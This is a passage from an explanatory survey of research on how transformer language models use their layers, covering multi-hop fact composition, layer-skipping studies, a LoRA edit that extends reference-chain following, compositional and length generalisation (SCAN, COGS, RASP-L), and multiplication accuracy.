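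Changing a vector and observing the effect on the answer gives better evidence of how a model computes than reading the vector does. Liu and colleagues replaced vectors with ones from a run with a corrupted starting entity. In GPT-J, replacing early vectors at the last few tokens hurt the answer more than replacing those at the starting entity. In Llama 3, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker. The early answer thus seems to influence GPT-J, the weaker model, considerably and Llama 3 much less.

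### New facts that don't combine

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up couples and birthplaces, so the models couldn't use shortcuts learned in pretraining. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such chains, the training data included both the single facts and the two-hop question. For another 243, it included only the single facts, which the models had to combine in the test.

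The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and were accurate on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. If the only problem had been that the facts were stored in a random order across layers, accuracy should have been about 50%.

The grokking experiments would predict this, because the birthplaces in the 243 chains never served as a second hop in training. To test whether the location of the facts caused the failure, Balesni and colleagues trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. This should have put each lookup in the right place, but the model still failed. The test isn't conclusive, since training in stages also made the model worse at the single facts, but it suggests that the right order is not sufficient.

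Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two representations of the same entity. A model trained on "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" learns to represent Hay as a word to write from the first sentence, and to use Hay as a word it reads from the second. The lookup for Hay's birthplace may therefore not respond to the vector that the lookup for Russ's spouse produces. Writing the name out avoids the problem, because the model then reads it like any other word.

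Models did better when they had learned the second fact in pretraining. After Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes directly name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such questions, it answered about 20% correctly. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so this was nearly a third of the questions it could have answered by combining facts. Models could also sometimes combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document.

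Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one natural fact makes such a difference. The model may already have used many natural facts as second hops during pretraining, in which case its upper layers would hold a usable copy of them.

### Recent models without written steps

Newer models are much better at combining natural facts. One test uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

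| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, all these models scored at or near chance, though GPT-6 Astra has since answered some questions of about that length. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these chains, even though it got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The figures for Gemini are slightly less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but it couldn't completely rule out reasoning that the interface didn't return.

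Opus 4 and Gemini achieved these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. It is probably a coincidence that these results are close to the one half and one sixth that a random order of facts would give. The added numbers are the same for every question and, like the padding that Svete and colleagues studied, allow more parallel work. In an ordinary transformer, they don't add depth or move facts between layers. Gemini must therefore already have had enough layers, with the facts in a usable order, for the additional questions it got right with the numbers.

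The grokking experiments suggest that models should combine well-known facts more easily, since training data contain more varied uses of them, but the evidence is mixed. On two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

The difference between parallel and successive lookups is much clearer. Gemini was right 89% of the time when it had to recall two numbers and add them, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but only 36% of the time when it had to add two numbers and then name the element whose atomic number was the sum. For Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, as in the age comparison by Wang and colleagues, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

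## How trained models use their layers

The Qwen3 models that He and colleagues tested have dozens of layers but failed on four lookups, so they must have been using most of their layers for something else. Researchers have disturbed the layers of trained models to try to find out what those layers do.

### Skipping and reordering layers

The simplest way to test whether a trained network needs a layer is to remove the layer without retraining. Researchers first did this with ResNets, image networks whose layers add their output to a running vector, as transformer layers do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts that ResNets kept working without the removed layer, while networks without this addition did not. The paper also reports the same test on a transformer, in which only the first layer was crucial.

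In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model, but the middle layers tolerated both kinds of change, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

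In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and left the first and last few in place. They skipped the middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs. Scores on most benchmarks fell gradually as they altered more layers. Shuffling or reversing the layers lowered scores less than skipping them, so a layer can still contribute when it runs out of order. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one lowered scores by far the most. The middle layers therefore seem to read and write vectors in a common format but perform different operations on them.

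Order mattered most for science exam questions and maths word problems. In one example, the model with parallel layers set up the multiplication of $16.50 by 3 correctly but got $50.50 instead of $49.50. Sun and colleagues also fed the averaged output back into the parallel layers for further rounds. Three rounds worked better than one, and the best number of rounds grew with the number of parallel layers. This is consistent with some layers needing the results of others.

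### Why the residual stream tolerates a swap

Suppose two neighbouring layers add f(x) and g(x) to the residual stream x. In the normal order, the result is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

and in the swapped order, it is

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

If layer f adds only a little to x, or changes x only in directions that don't affect layer g's output, then g(x + f(x)) is close to g(x). If g also has little effect on f, applying them in either order gives roughly x + f(x) + g(x). Deleting f then removes f(x) but barely changes what g adds. Without a residual stream, the output would be g(f(x)), and deleting f would give g an input unlike any it received in training.

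The approximation fails when g depends on what f adds, as in the two-hop question about "Imagine". Predicting a word in ordinary text rarely requires such a chain, so a model could keep 95% of its accuracy in a swapping test and still fail most of the two-hop questions it used to answer correctly.

Lad and colleagues think that the residual stream makes training more likely to produce several short paths to the same prediction, so losing one does little harm. They also find that the layers work in a rough order, which remains mostly intact when neighbouring layers are swapped. Early layers combine pieces of words into words and names, and the next ones build up features such as a word's meaning in context. Later layers turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last few suppress unlikely candidates. The boundaries between these stages are approximate.

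### What the second half of the stack adds

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined whether later layers build on earlier ones. Most of its measurements come from running Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on ten maths word problems. The size of what each layer adds to the residual stream, relative to the size of the stream itself, drops sharply around the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers.

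Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on all later layers. A layer's output at one token can help predict the next token, and attention can also carry it to later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected the processing of later tokens, but it changed the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and computes few results that the model can reuse.

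One study compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48, to test whether a deeper model computes anything new. For every pair of layers, one from each model, it trained a linear map to predict the deep model's vectors from the shallow model's. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. This suggests that the deeper model spreads much the same computation over more, smaller steps. However, the test covers only one pair of models, and it measures error relative to the whole vector, so it could miss a new intermediate result that takes up only a small part of that vector.

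The extra layers are still useful. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models, which have had no further training as assistants, and found that deeper ones scored better on benchmarks, even after controlling for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. Averaging L estimates with independent errors divides the mean squared error by L, and no estimate has to build on another.

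### Do harder problems use more layers?

If models used extra layers to combine intermediate results, the later layers should matter more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues summarised this in a depth score,

d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on the processing of later tokens. The score did not rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a maths problem. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their layers either. But some of these measures are unstable. One of them put the effective depth of a 28-layer model at layer 1 for grade-school maths and at layer 24 for competition maths.

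Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which may have been easy to predict. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this by using family stories with one-word answers. In a short story, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that she is Michael's daughter. The longest stories in the main tests required ten such relations. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

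Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories. When they trained all the weights, the answers for longer stories emerged at clearly later layers, but accuracy fell on stories longer than those in training. When they trained only the attention weights, the models were just as accurate on the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models used all their available depth for stories of the training lengths, leaving no layers for longer ones.

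Training influences how much of its depth a model uses. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models that gain layers gradually during training use their later layers more than conventionally trained ones. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problems changed its use of depth only slightly.

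### Following chains of references

The strongest evidence that models fail long before they run out of layers comes from Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*. They gave models short programs like this one:

```
K = apple
M = chair
B = K
T = M
D = B
P = T
print(D)
```

D refers to B, B refers to K, and K is "apple". The other chain is a decoy, so guessing between the two nouns gives 50% accuracy. The text contains every fact needed, so it doesn't matter which layers store which facts. Each line refers only to earlier lines, so causal masking doesn't block pointer doubling, which could handle 24 lines in about five rounds. Even with one lookup per layer, 24 layers would be enough.

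Jin and colleagues tested 13 base models with 16 to 64 layers from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They define a model's reach as the longest chain it follows with at least 80% accuracy, interpolating between whole numbers of lines. The models' reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. On programs with three chains, where guessing gives 33%, Qwen3-8B scored 83.5% on chains of three lines, 54% on four and 41.5% on five. Larger models within a family tended to have a slightly longer reach, but two OLMo-3 models with 32 and 64 layers both had a reach of about 2.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 43 layers, had a reach of 4.0.

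Jin and colleagues then froze all the weights of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and inserted one small operation before layer 14 (they number the layers from zero). It changes the vector h at each token to

s·h + B·A·h

Here h has 4,096 entries. The matrix A reduces them to eight numbers, B expands these back to 4,096, and s is a single number that ended up very close to 1. The operation has 2 · 8 · 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 adjustable numbers, less than 0.01% of the model. Researchers call this kind of compact edit a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and its rank here is eight. The training programs had two chains of up to 20 lines. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

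On chains of 24 lines, the edit raised accuracy from 15.5% to 99%. Part of this gain came from getting the model to answer with one of the two nouns, which does not require following references. The unedited model must often have answered with something else, because it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between them. The same kind of edit at layer 26 corrected this but did little else, and accuracy there was 54.5%. The rest of the improvement, from about 55% to 99%, requires following the chain. A second edit, trained on chains of up to 40 lines, worked on chains of up to 50.

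### The relay

The edit processes each token separately, so the model's own attention has to move information between tokens to follow a reference. To trace this, Jin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a line's vector which of the two chains it belongs to. In the unedited Qwen3-8B, the classifiers worked for the second line almost immediately, for the third from layer 9 and for the fourth from layer 17. They didn't work for a fifth line at any layer. At the last token of the prompt, the model can follow another one or two references, and near layer 32 it copies the noun.

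With the edit in place, the lines continued to pass this information down the chain. Jin and colleagues call this a relay. The table shows its progress on chains of 16 lines, together with how far up its own chain a line's attention reached:

| Layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last line the relay has reached | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Lines up that attention reaches (at most) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

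Their measurements suggest how this works. Each line first attends to its parent, the line that defines the variable on its right-hand side, and picks up the variable names there. In the example, "D = B" picks up K from "B = K", and any line that refers to D can then pick up both B and K. As these names move down the chain, lines can use them to find and attend directly to lines further up. If one of those lines already carries the identity of its chain, that identity passes down several lines in one step. The reach of attention grows by one or two lines per layer, whereas in the textbook shortcut it doubles.

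To test the account, Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to its parent. Doing this in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines to 53%, 48% and 55%, which is about chance. Blocking attention to the corresponding lines of the other chain left accuracy at 99%, 93% and 90%. Blocking attention to the parent lines in layers 23 to 29, after the relay had finished, left accuracy at 100%, 100% and 98%.

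Disabling ten attention heads that read parent lines reduced accuracy from 89% to 53% on 16-line chains whose lines were in a less regular order. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers only reduced it to 83%. The frozen model already contains these heads, so the edit starts a computation that the model's existing weights carry out.

Pretraining builds this ability gradually. Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of edit on early versions of OLMo-3-7B. The edited model's reach was about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, 10.2 after 84 billion and 23.7 after 336 billion. The unedited model's reach stayed below two lines throughout, so its answers did not show the change.

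### The edit has to come early enough

When Jin and colleagues moved the edit in Qwen3-8B from layer 20 to layer 21, its reach fell from 20.5 lines to 5.2. They found similar limits between layers 12 and 15 in OLMo-3-7B and between layers 13 and 15 in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 21, Qwen3-8B still has 15 layers to run, which can continue a relay that is already under way but can't start one. The order of the layers therefore matters a great deal here, even though swapping neighbouring layers hardly changes average scores on ordinary text.

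Looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, allow a cleaner test of this. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs them four times. When Jin and colleagues applied an edit only in the last loop, the reach was 21.6 lines for an edit at layer 6 but only 2.6 for one at layer 20, compared with 2.5 for the unedited model. When they applied an edit at layer 20 in every loop, the reach was at least 24. The middle layers have already run by the time layer 20 is edited, but they run again in the next loop and can use the edit then. The back-patching experiments by Biran and colleagues worked on the same principle.

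Which layers remain after the edit matters much more than how many. The larger Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers per loop. An edit at layer 24 of its last loop reached only 4.7 lines, even though half the block was still left to run, while an edit at layer 12 reached 9.6.

Repeating layers does little to extend the reach of a model that never starts the relay. On programs with three chains, the unedited Ouro-1.4B had a reach of 2.3 lines after three loops and 2.2 after five. With an edit trained on up to 40 lines and applied in every loop, its reach on programs with two chains was 60 lines after four loops and at least 160 after eight. After twelve loops, three times the number used in training, the reach fell to 20. The reach of Huginn, another looped model, also rose and then fell. With an edit, it was 58 lines after 16 repetitions of the model's core layers and 13 after 64.

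Depth becomes a constraint once the relay is running. On 64-line chains, the edited Qwen3-8B was right 34% of the time. Running layers 14 to 22 a second time, with an edit trained for this, raised accuracy to 66%, and a third run raised it to 92%. The default limit of about three lines therefore comes from how the model learned to use its layers, and the number of useful layers starts to matter at around 50 lines.

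### How far the result carries over

Training the edit took 19,200 example programs, so its success shows what the frozen layers can do with a suitable signal rather than what the model can do on its own. The edit also works best on programs like those it was trained on. Accuracy was 58% on 16-line programs with a third chain, and 76.5% on 24-line programs in which the lines of two chains were randomly mixed. An edit trained on short three-chain programs did transfer to some new wording, raising accuracy on sentences such as "B means the same as A" from 0% to 94% for chains of five.

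Jin and colleagues also trained new edits on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the relevant paragraphs in the prompt, Qwen3-8B answered 52.9% of the questions correctly without an edit, 64.3% with an edit at layer 6, and 51.3% with an edit at layer 30. An edit trained on questions that need only one fact didn't help, so the gain probably doesn't come only from better answer formatting.

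The same preference for early layers doesn't prove that a relay produces these answers, and much of the improvement on MuSiQue may come from a simpler change. Adding one fixed vector to every token at layer 14 improved the MuSiQue score by 7.8 points, almost as much as the 9.3 points from the full edit. On reference chains in Ouro-1.4B, a fixed vector was far less effective, reaching 7.1 lines after four loops compared with 26.7 for the edit. Because the prompts contain all the necessary facts, these experiments also don't test whether an edit could help with facts that only a model's lower layers store.

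## Tests of generalisation to new combinations

The edit that Jin and colleagues trained worked best on programs like those in its training data. Many networks similarly score almost perfectly on a random sample of new examples but fail when familiar parts appear in an unfamiliar arrangement. Researchers call the ability to handle such arrangements compositional generalisation. They measure it by leaving chosen combinations out of the training data and then testing the network on them.

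### "Walk twice", "jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small artificial language for this purpose, called SCAN. A network reads a command and has to write out the matching actions:

```
walk twice             WALK WALK
jump left              LTURN JUMP
run around right       RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN
turn left after look   LOOK LTURN
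```

The language has 13 words and 6 actions, and its rules allow 20,910 commands. A learner that knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice" if it assumes that "jump" behaves like "walk".

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks and split the commands between training and testing in several ways. The table gives the best result for each split.

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
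|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All with up to 22 actions | All with 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only on its own, other verbs in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only on its own, other verbs in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

When the commands were split at random between training and testing, the networks needed surprisingly little training data. One network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the remaining commands right.

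"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because its action, LTURN, also appears in the training answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump". After training, the network's vectors for "run" and "look" were close, with a cosine of 0.73 (1 means the same direction). The closest match for "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned that "jump" was the same kind of word. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

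*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to biases in the training set. In the original "jump" data, "jump" appears only as a complete command, so a network that outputs JUMP and stops whenever it sees the word is never wrong in training. People expect "jump" to combine like "walk" because they already know many verbs, but these networks started with no such knowledge.

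The fixed order of computation can't explain this failure, because the network that failed on "jump twice" was recurrent. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every word, so it takes more steps for longer commands and can use every operation at each step. A transformer is restricted in both respects.

The failure on longer commands had at least two causes, one of which was that the network often stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best-scoring network to keep writing until it had produced the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still got the other 39.8% of commands wrong.

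*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applied the same idea to English sentences, which a network must translate into logical formulas. A phrase like "the cake on the plate" might appear only as the object of a sentence in training, then as the subject in the test. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on new combinations. Scores on new combinations varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of the formulas' notation strongly affect these scores, so some of the errors are weak evidence about whether a network has grasped the meaning of a sentence.

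### Practice with changing grammars

If the networks failed on "jump" because nothing in their training rewarded the right assumption, training that does reward it should help. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this by giving a transformer a new miniature language in every training episode. In one episode, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for repeating the previous word's output three times, so "dax fep" means three red circles. In the next episode, the same words mean something else. Each episode contains a few worked examples, followed by new instructions. Memorising what "dax" means doesn't help, so the network can only succeed by learning how to infer meanings from the examples and combine them, which is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

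Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples in one such language and then 10 new instructions. The participants' answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer had to be longer than any in the examples. The transformer, which had about 1.4 million weights and had trained on 100,000 episodes with other grammars, scored 82.4% and 77.8%.

The network matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The network's preferred answer to each instruction, without random sampling, is a better measure of what it could do. In the most systematic of ten training runs, all of these answers were correct.

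They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by changing what the words mean from one episode to the next. On combinations with "jump", a transformer with ordinary training was wrong 99.27% of the time, while one with meta-learning was wrong 0.22% of the time. On new combinations with "around right", meta-learning reduced the error rate from 51.13% to 0.04%. Both networks consisted of standard transformer parts, although the meta-learning network processed its worked examples separately to handle long inputs.

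This is strong evidence that architecture is not the sole cause of the failure. A transformer still runs its layers in a fixed order after meta-learning, yet it went from failing almost completely to scoring almost perfectly. The result also answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, since a network without built-in symbols learned to use a new word in any role.

But the same method had an error rate of 100% on SCAN commands with longer action sequences and on the three COGS tests that require new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when it makes a new problem resemble the training episodes, and that the network can't handle episodes of an unfamiliar kind. Their transformer produced longer answers in the miniature languages, so they think suitable episodes might help with length too.

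### Multiplication from familiar fragments

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made a broader claim about language models. It represented a calculation as a graph in which each intermediate result is a node. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6, then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, and the answer, 343. Larger numbers make the graph wider and deeper.

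GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training data included every step of the working. They trained one version for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether it would suddenly begin to generalise, as the small network with invented facts did, but it did not.

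They propose that a transformer matches fragments of the graph to fragments it has seen in training, without learning the procedure that connects them. Their main evidence is that the partial calculations behind correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. They also looked at four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from the training data. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% followed written working with at least one mistake, so the model can't have derived them from that working alone.

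The first of these findings is only a correlation. Products with many zeros, for instance, could be easier and also have more common fragments. Reusing fragments isn't in itself a sign of failure, since people rely on memorised times tables when they do long multiplication. But a model must also be able to arrange the fragments in a new order, and *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) suggests that this ability changes with model size. Small Qwen2.5 models were clearly more accurate on products that appear in a text corpus. Larger models made much more structured errors, such as answers that were off by exactly 10 or 20, which a person can also produce by making one slip in long multiplication.

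### Do errors have to compound?

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that long calculations must fail. If every step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and no mistake is repaired, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-step calculation succeeds 37% of the time.

Dziri and colleagues also allow for lucky recoveries. Let s_n be the probability that the result is right after n steps, and let c be the highest probability that a step turns a wrong result into a right one. Then

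s_n ≤ (1 − ε)·s_(n−1) + c·(1 − s_(n−1))

and in the long run s_n can't stay above c/(c + ε). They assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right answer by chance. With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, the limit is 9%.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to anyone or anything that makes mistakes when calculating, and the practical conclusion depends entirely on the values of ε and c. With an error rate of 0.01% per step, 100 steps succeed 99% of the time. A model that checks its work can also have a much higher c. If it catches a fifth of its mistakes at each step, the limit is 95% even when ε is 1%.

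Newer models show that these numbers can change a great deal. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested multiplication on numbers with up to 15 significant digits:

| Model | Little or no written reasoning | Long written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
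| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

GPT-5 used an average of 8,749 tokens per problem for its high score of 97.8%, and 21 for its low one. If every token carried an independent risk of an irreversible mistake, the high score would require an error rate of about one in 400,000 tokens. GPT-5 may be that reliable, but more plausibly it corrects some of its errors. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but they couldn't rule out hidden tool use by the closed models.

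Scores have risen further since. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplication problems right, from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. A year earlier, no model had solved the hardest problem. The three models probably wrote out their working, because *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models can't do five-digit multiplication when they have to answer directly, though most models get three-digit multiplication right more than 90% of the time.

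### Two layers are enough for four digits

An experiment on small networks suggests that the remaining weakness in direct answers comes from training rather than a shortage of layers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, written with the last digit first. Under standard training, models with 2 layers and models with 12 layers both had less than 1% accuracy.

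A 2-layer network reached 100% accuracy when training started with all the intermediate steps and gradually removed them, leaving only the question and the answer. Its first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier tokens. The second layer collects the products it needs for the next digit of the answer. The network writes one digit per forward pass, so it can also use the digits it has already written.

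With standard training, the network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between, which depend on many digit pairs at once. Bai and colleagues then added a second training goal, predicting the running sum behind each digit. The network trained this way also reached perfect accuracy, without any written steps in the data. Two layers are therefore enough to perform the calculation, but standard training didn't produce a network that does so.

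Bai and colleagues attribute models' difficulty with multiplication to the distance between the digits that must be combined. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that this distance comes from writing the problem in a single line. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only two digits and a carry.

Pretrained models' errors don't look much like a chain of steps gone wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems to answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity (even or odd) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This model seems to estimate the size of the answer and the parity of some digits more reliably than the digits themselves. The Llama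 and Gemma models in the test didn't show the parity effect, so it isn't a general property of transformers.

### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

SCAN's longer commands and the multiplication of larger numbers both test length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks but fail on others that look no harder. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting which tasks they will succeed on in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023).

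Their rule uses RASP-L, a small programming language designed to match what a transformer does. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer, and either changes every token separately or moves information between tokens as attention does. Programs can't contain loops or branching statements. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

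Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them. To count from 2 to 5, for example, the program looks up the two numbers in the question, compares the last number written with the end point, and then either stops or adds 1. The same steps work for a count of any length. A transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100. When all the training counts had the same length, it didn't extend to longer counts at all.

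The models also worked on longer inputs when sorting, finding the most common item and copying a list without repeated items, all of which have short programs. They failed on longer inputs for addition, parity and copying a list with many repetitions, which lack such programs. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

The two copying tasks show that the number of steps isn't always the problem. If no item occurs twice, the network looks in the original list for the item it has just written and copies the one after it. In a list of only a's and b's, each letter occurs many times, so the network has to keep track of its exact position instead. Each item still takes very few steps to copy, but the network becomes unreliable at finding the right place beyond the positions used in training.

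Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to redesign the tasks on which networks had failed. For addition, they put matching letters in front of digits that belong together, as in "a5 b4 + a3 b7", so the network could find a digit by its letter. They also had it write the last digit first, so each carry depended only on what came before. With both changes, most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits were perfect on sums of 50 digits, even with the longest possible chain of carries. For parity, they let the network write down a running result, which turns a loop of n steps into n forward passes with one step each.

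*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes how Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, using a related language called C-RASP. Under a formal model of training, if a C-RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on shorter inputs provably solves it on longer ones too. Experiments suggest that transformers fail on longer inputs when no such program exists. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 if the task had a C-RASP program. On other tasks, accuracy fell steadily as the strings got longer.

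According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantee covers only an idealised series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that settle on the same algorithm. It doesn't give the length at which this happens. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general method can compute that length from the C-RASP program, even for programs with only two layers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) nevertheless calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of.

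The fixed order of computation explains only part of these results. A RASP-L program is a short list of operations that each run once, always in the same order, so transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that such a list can solve. The list also has to be simple, because a fixed transformer can compute parity at every length, but training doesn't find a solution that generalises to longer inputs.

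### Which training sets are enough

New combinations of the same length are more hopeful, because they don't require more steps than the network needed in training. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether an ordinary network can learn them without special design. They defined each task by mixing a few modules from a larger set. Each module is a table of weights, and adding the chosen tables together gives a small network that determines the right answers. Choosing 3 of 16 modules gives 560 combinations, and they also varied the strength of each module. They trained plain layered networks, without attention, on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

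With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the predictions for new combinations were almost perfect, whether the network received a list of the modules, a description in words or only a few worked examples. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks did better, although they could have memorised more.

A theorem may explain this. For a fixed accuracy, a network can handle every combination with a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising all combinations takes exponentially more units. But Redhardt and colleagues didn't prove that gradient descent finds the compact solution.

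Their results depend heavily on which tasks are in the training set. Every module has to appear in it, and no group of modules may appear only with each other. If modules 1 to 8 never occur with modules 9 to 16, several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on tasks that mix the two groups. More data of the same kind can't determine which rule is right. Scores were also lower when some modules appeared only rarely.

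The "jump" test in SCAN has the same gap. "Jump" occurs only on its own in the training data, so the data alone don't determine what "jump twice" means. The test is therefore a fair measure of whether a network shares people's assumptions about language, but a poor one of whether its layers can combine two operations.

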